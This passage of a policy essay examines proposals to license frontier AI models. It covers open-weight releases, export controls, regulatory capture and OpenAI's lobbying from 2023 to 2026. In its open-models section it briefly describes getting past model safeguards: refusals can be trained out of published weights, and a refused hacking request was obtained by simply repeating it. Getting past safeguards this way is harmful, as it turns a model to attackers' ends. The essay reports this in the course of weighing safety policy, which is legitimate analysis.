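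The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards than about how much the model would help an attacker.

### License conditions after release

Defenders of open models object to Altman's plan for a different reason. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed*, noted on the day of the hearing that open models could already do some of the things Altman wanted to license, such as influencing a person's political views. As open models improve, more of them will cross any fixed threshold. Their developers would then need a license but could not meet some of its usual conditions.

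Developers of open models can meet a requirement to test before release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. A licensing agency could use the same interval to decide whether to allow publication. It would also have to test modified versions of the model, because users will modify it. Wallace and colleagues tested modified versions of gpt-oss, but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place, so its results may understate what a determined user could do.

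A requirement to keep safeguards in place is harder to adapt to open models. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got it to comply without retraining by repeating the request a few times.

A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, and reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that the model resisted attempts to teach it the material with up to 300 million tokens of text. It could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. The method will probably work less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. An agency could accept such filtering as meeting a license condition on biological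 risk, and refuse to let developers publish models that pose risks for which no comparable safeguard exists.

Developers cannot monitor copies of an open model that people run privately. Cloud companies that run open models for customers can look for misuse, and a license could require developers to report incidents they hear about. Neither measure would detect a criminal group that runs the model on its own computers.

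No one can recall a model's weights after publication. An agency could order the developer to stop distributing them and ask websites to take them down, but people who already had copies would keep them. The agency would therefore have to discover any danger before publication, whereas it can withdraw a closed model's license afterward. SB 1047 accounted for the lack of a recall by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which made the rule possible to obey but did nothing about other copies. The closest substitute for a recall is to delay publication, with the developer first offering the model as a hosted service and releasing the weights once defenders have had time to prepare.

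### Models from abroad

A US licensing requirement would not bind the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models Americans can download. CAISI got Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, where it is publicly available. If Congress licensed only American developers, their customers could switch to Chinese models that had not been reviewed.

The US government can also restrict AI models through export controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department in June 2026 required Anthropic to hold a license before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. It could do this because it ran the models itself. No such order could turn off weights that people had already downloaded.

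Congress could forbid American businesses to use Chinese open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes this in a July 2026 company statement because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He argues that safety testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Meanwhile, some lawmakers want to compete with China through a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

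### Exemptions that lawmakers have tried

The EU AI Act partially exempts open models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free license that lets others use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends at the act's systemic-risk tier, which normally starts at 10^25 operations. The act comes close to Altman's proposal, since being open spares a developer some paperwork but doesn't excuse a powerful model from safety duties. Its weakness is the compute threshold, because the European Commission would have to individually designate a model that falls below it, such as Kimi K2.5, to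 apply the stricter rules.

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for open models, but developers with revenue of $500 million or less avoid its heaviest duties, even if their models are very capable. According to CAISI, Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, and its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An American company with the same revenue and an equally capable model would avoid those duties.

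Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, would match each duty to what a developer knows and controls. His main example is a California law that requires operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, and may have no central user accounts, so they could not comply without redesigning their software. Legislators amended the law to exempt those who distribute software that others may copy, change and pass on. Slater does not conclude that open projects should be exempt from regulation in general.

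His principle would make an AI developer responsible for the training data, the tests and the decision to publish the model. A cloud company would be responsible for monitoring its customers, and a business for the product it builds. This is fairer than asking a developer to supervise strangers. It would also justify strict duties before publication, when the developer still has full control.

The reported White House exemption does the opposite. If a closed model and an open model were equally capable, the government would test only the closed one, even though its developer can still correct it after release. The later review that Xinhua describes might come after thousands of people had downloaded the open model's weights.

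### The 2026 open letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August. In the letter, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. They do not ask for a complete exemption. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers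 to preserve access to open models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported fully exempting weaker models developed by startups and universities. But he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter's signatories could accept much of this, depending on what counts as a premature restriction.

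They disagree more clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, can point to his own company, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's models. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because the repairs already existed but users had not yet received them.

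Amodei's strongest example is biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions. These tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but an agency would also have to estimate how fast hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers could respond.

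## Was the proposal an attempt at regulatory capture?

OpenAI proposed a licensing requirement that it could have afforded to meet more easily than almost any other developer. Critics soon accused it of seeking regulatory capture by using safety rules to keep competitors out.

### How a license can protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture, though it never uses the term, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry could ask for a subsidy instead, but that would attract new firms that want a share of it. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics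 Board had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

One of his examples resembles the dispute over AI thresholds. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Heavy trucks damage roads, so a limit can be reasonable. But Texas and Louisiana based the limit on how many railroad stations a truck served, which doesn't affect the damage it does to the road. A truck that served two or more stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000 pounds of cargo, while a truck that served one could carry 14,000.

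A licensing requirement can favor large firms even if nobody intends it to, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. In 2023 this advantage mattered little, because few startups could have afforded to train a frontier model anyway.

Suppose a license costs $10 million in tests, audits and legal fees. If training a model costs $100 million, the license adds 10% to the cost. But if better algorithms cut the training cost to a sixth, roughly a year's progress by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the same license adds 60%. A license that hardly affects competition when Congress creates it could become a serious barrier within a few years.

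Useful rules can also favor large companies over small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gives the example of drug testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators. He also cites the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which led many smaller banks to exit. An essay in ProMarket also criticizes Stigler for overclaiming with the phrase "as a rule." Evidence that a license would help OpenAI therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted it for that reason, or that the public would be worse off.

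### The accusers and their interests

Sitting beside Altman at the hearing, Marcus warned that Congress might appear to act while only managing to "keep out the little players", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". Hawley said agencies usually get captured by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

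Marcus and Blumenthal were describing a risk, and both told Altman they believed his concern was sincere. Others were more hostile to the plan. On 10 June 2023 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in AI as Normal Technology, subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". A month later, Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that licensing would concentrate power and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

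In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported. He cast as bootleggers the chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source projects. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. In a social media post that month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

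Several of the accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, Ng runs a fund that creates them, and Meta was competing with OpenAI by giving away its model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor, academics with a book deal, had a less obvious stake, although Kapoor had once worked as a software engineer at Facebook, according to VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*.

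Critics who call licensing both unenforceable and a barrier to competition need to reconcile the two claims. Both could be true if startups obeyed the law but criminals and foreign developers did not. The public would then get little safety in return for less competition.

### The replies, and who would draw the line

One answer to the charge is that Altman wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which reduces his financial motive, though a chief executive can want his company to win for other reasons. A self-interested proposal can also be right. Drug companies profit when testing rules keep out rivals, but patients still benefit from the tests.

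But the value of an exemption depended on the threshold, which Altman left open. The leading companies had most of the experts and the only access to their unreleased models, so any agency would have needed their help to write the tests. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send him names. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked scientific expertise. An agency could also lower the threshold later. Altman expected a compute threshold to fall as algorithms improved, and if it fell far enough, the rules would cover the startups he had promised to exempt.

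Stigler's paper also contains a reason to expect the exemption to last. Small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest 3.8%. AI startups might use similar influence to defend their exemption, and developers of open models now have Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta as allies.

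### What OpenAI did next

A month after the hearing, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents from freedom-of-information requests to report that OpenAI had worked to weaken the EU AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. In 2022 the company had repeatedly told European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties such as transparency and traceability. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

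OpenAI's lobbying is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headline suggests, because it concerned models from 2022, and Altman told Hirono that even those from 2023 did not need a license. It does show that the company resisted binding rules on its own products when a legislature was close to passing them.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent away. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. Altman had asked for a federal agency, so OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting him. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 that September left large developers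 without a binding state safety law for another year.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and barely mentioned safety. He also said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2023 he had wanted tests that a model must pass before deployment and an agency that could revoke a developer's license. Fear of China alone does not explain the change, because he had already told Welch in 2023 that a new agency might let China get ahead.

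OpenAI went further that November in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which described systems that could beat the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions and seemed about 80% of the way to an AI researcher. Yet the company wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and on almost all uses of AI at about that level, and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. If superintelligence arrived quickly, it expected ordinary regulation to help little and proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments. In June 2023 Altman had suggested licensing models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe. Models had improved enormously since then, but OpenAI still described special oversight as a future need.

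OpenAI asked for more regulation in 2026. Its June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Large developers would also have to hire outside auditors every year and protect unreleased model weights from theft. But CAISI's role would be only to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

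In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based rules before it adjourned. He wanted them to cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and spare startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He added that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents. He also announced support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, citing a recent jump in capabilities.

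These are real obligations that OpenAI itself would bear. The company also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. But neither the blueprint nor Lehane's post includes a request for Congress to create a license or give an agency the power to block a release, which was the main feature of the 2023 proposal.

### Licensing without a statute

By then the government was already deciding who could use some new models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and White House officials began discussing reviews of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security. A draft executive order would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New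 Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). President Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against China.

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted it as a sign that the administration still had little desire to regulate.

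Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and Altman called the news "bad". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

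No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. The government had in effect used the two main powers of a licensing agency, approving one release and temporarily revoking another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded by 26 June that the voluntary program was really an involuntary system of preapproval.

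In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the order called for, but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that a group led by the National Security Agency was assigned to write it. The process for deciding which models are covered is classified, and lawyers at Wilson Sonsini warn that a developer has few ways to challenge the decision. In October Conner was still asking who had access to the framework and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

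OpenAI cooperated but did not want government vetting of a model's first users to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. The legal basis is also doubtful: a second essay in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and one in the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control law is poorly suited to the purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a president who controls whether a company can sell its models can extract concessions from it, including over what the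 models say. Conner points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

Few of these objections apply to government review itself. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. The first Just Security essay supports the order's plan for a government benchmark of hacking ability, and its only criticism is that the review is not binding. Checking a dangerous model before release also spares customers the disruption they suffered in June, when Fable became unavailable after they had begun using it. A statute could provide the published threshold, deadline and right of appeal that the current arrangement lacks.

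Stigler's theory does not explain this episode well. The order came from the White House, and it burdened two of the leading companies while the administration reportedly exempted open models. The more immediate danger is political control of the companies. Still, secrecy may eventually favor incumbents, because OpenAI and Anthropic know the officials and have been through the process, while a newcomer cannot read the rules.

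### Three readings of the record

Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and changed his mind as circumstances changed. In September 2026, OpenAI supported bills it had not endorsed before and gave new capabilities as the reason, which fits this reading. But between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation declined while models became far more capable, the opposite of what one would expect from a company responding mainly to danger. OpenAI may have come to fear bad regulation more, or adapted to an administration that disliked any regulation.

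A second possibility is that OpenAI supports strict regulation only while it is distant. The company favored a license for future systems, but opposed SB 1047 when the bill was close to becoming law. In 2025 it opposed requiring approval before release, and it later opposed government-controlled access when that delayed GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI now supports several state laws and wants Congress to impose mandatory duties immediately, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. A narrower version still fits, because since 2024 OpenAI has accepted duties to test, report and undergo audits, but has not backed a law that would let an agency stop it from releasing a model.

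On the third reading, OpenAI still wants to shape the rules in its favor but no longer needs licensing to do it. If a federal law overrode state laws, OpenAI would have only one legislature to persuade and one agency to work with, and the agency would develop some of its tests with the companies. But a single set of rules would also help startups, which have less money to spend on complying with several. OpenAI has also endorsed state laws it could have fought, and it says the federal law should build on them.

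OpenAI's objection to the GPT-5.6 process is evidence against the original accusation of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors might have welcomed the process. The evidence is not conclusive. This form of licensing was secret, had no statutory limits and put officials in control, and OpenAI might still welcome a license that it had helped to design.

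The three readings predict different behavior in situations that could still arise:

| Evidence | Sincere concern | Support only at a distance | Influence by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress proposes a public licensing law that covers OpenAI's next model | OpenAI supports it or asks for specific repairs | OpenAI asks for a higher threshold or a later start | OpenAI's support depends on its role in writing the tests |
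| Congress keeps the blueprint's safety duties but lets states add stricter ones | OpenAI still supports the bill | OpenAI's support depends on how soon the duties begin | OpenAI withdraws its support |
| Internal messages from 2023 become public | Staff discuss dangers and how an agency could reduce them | Staff expect no law for years | Staff discuss competitors and control of the standards |

Drafts and amendments that OpenAI sends to legislators would be more informative than its public posts. The European documents showed which category OpenAI wanted to avoid. Comparable records from Congress could show whether OpenAI asks for a threshold that its next model would cross, and whether it gives up anything to get one.
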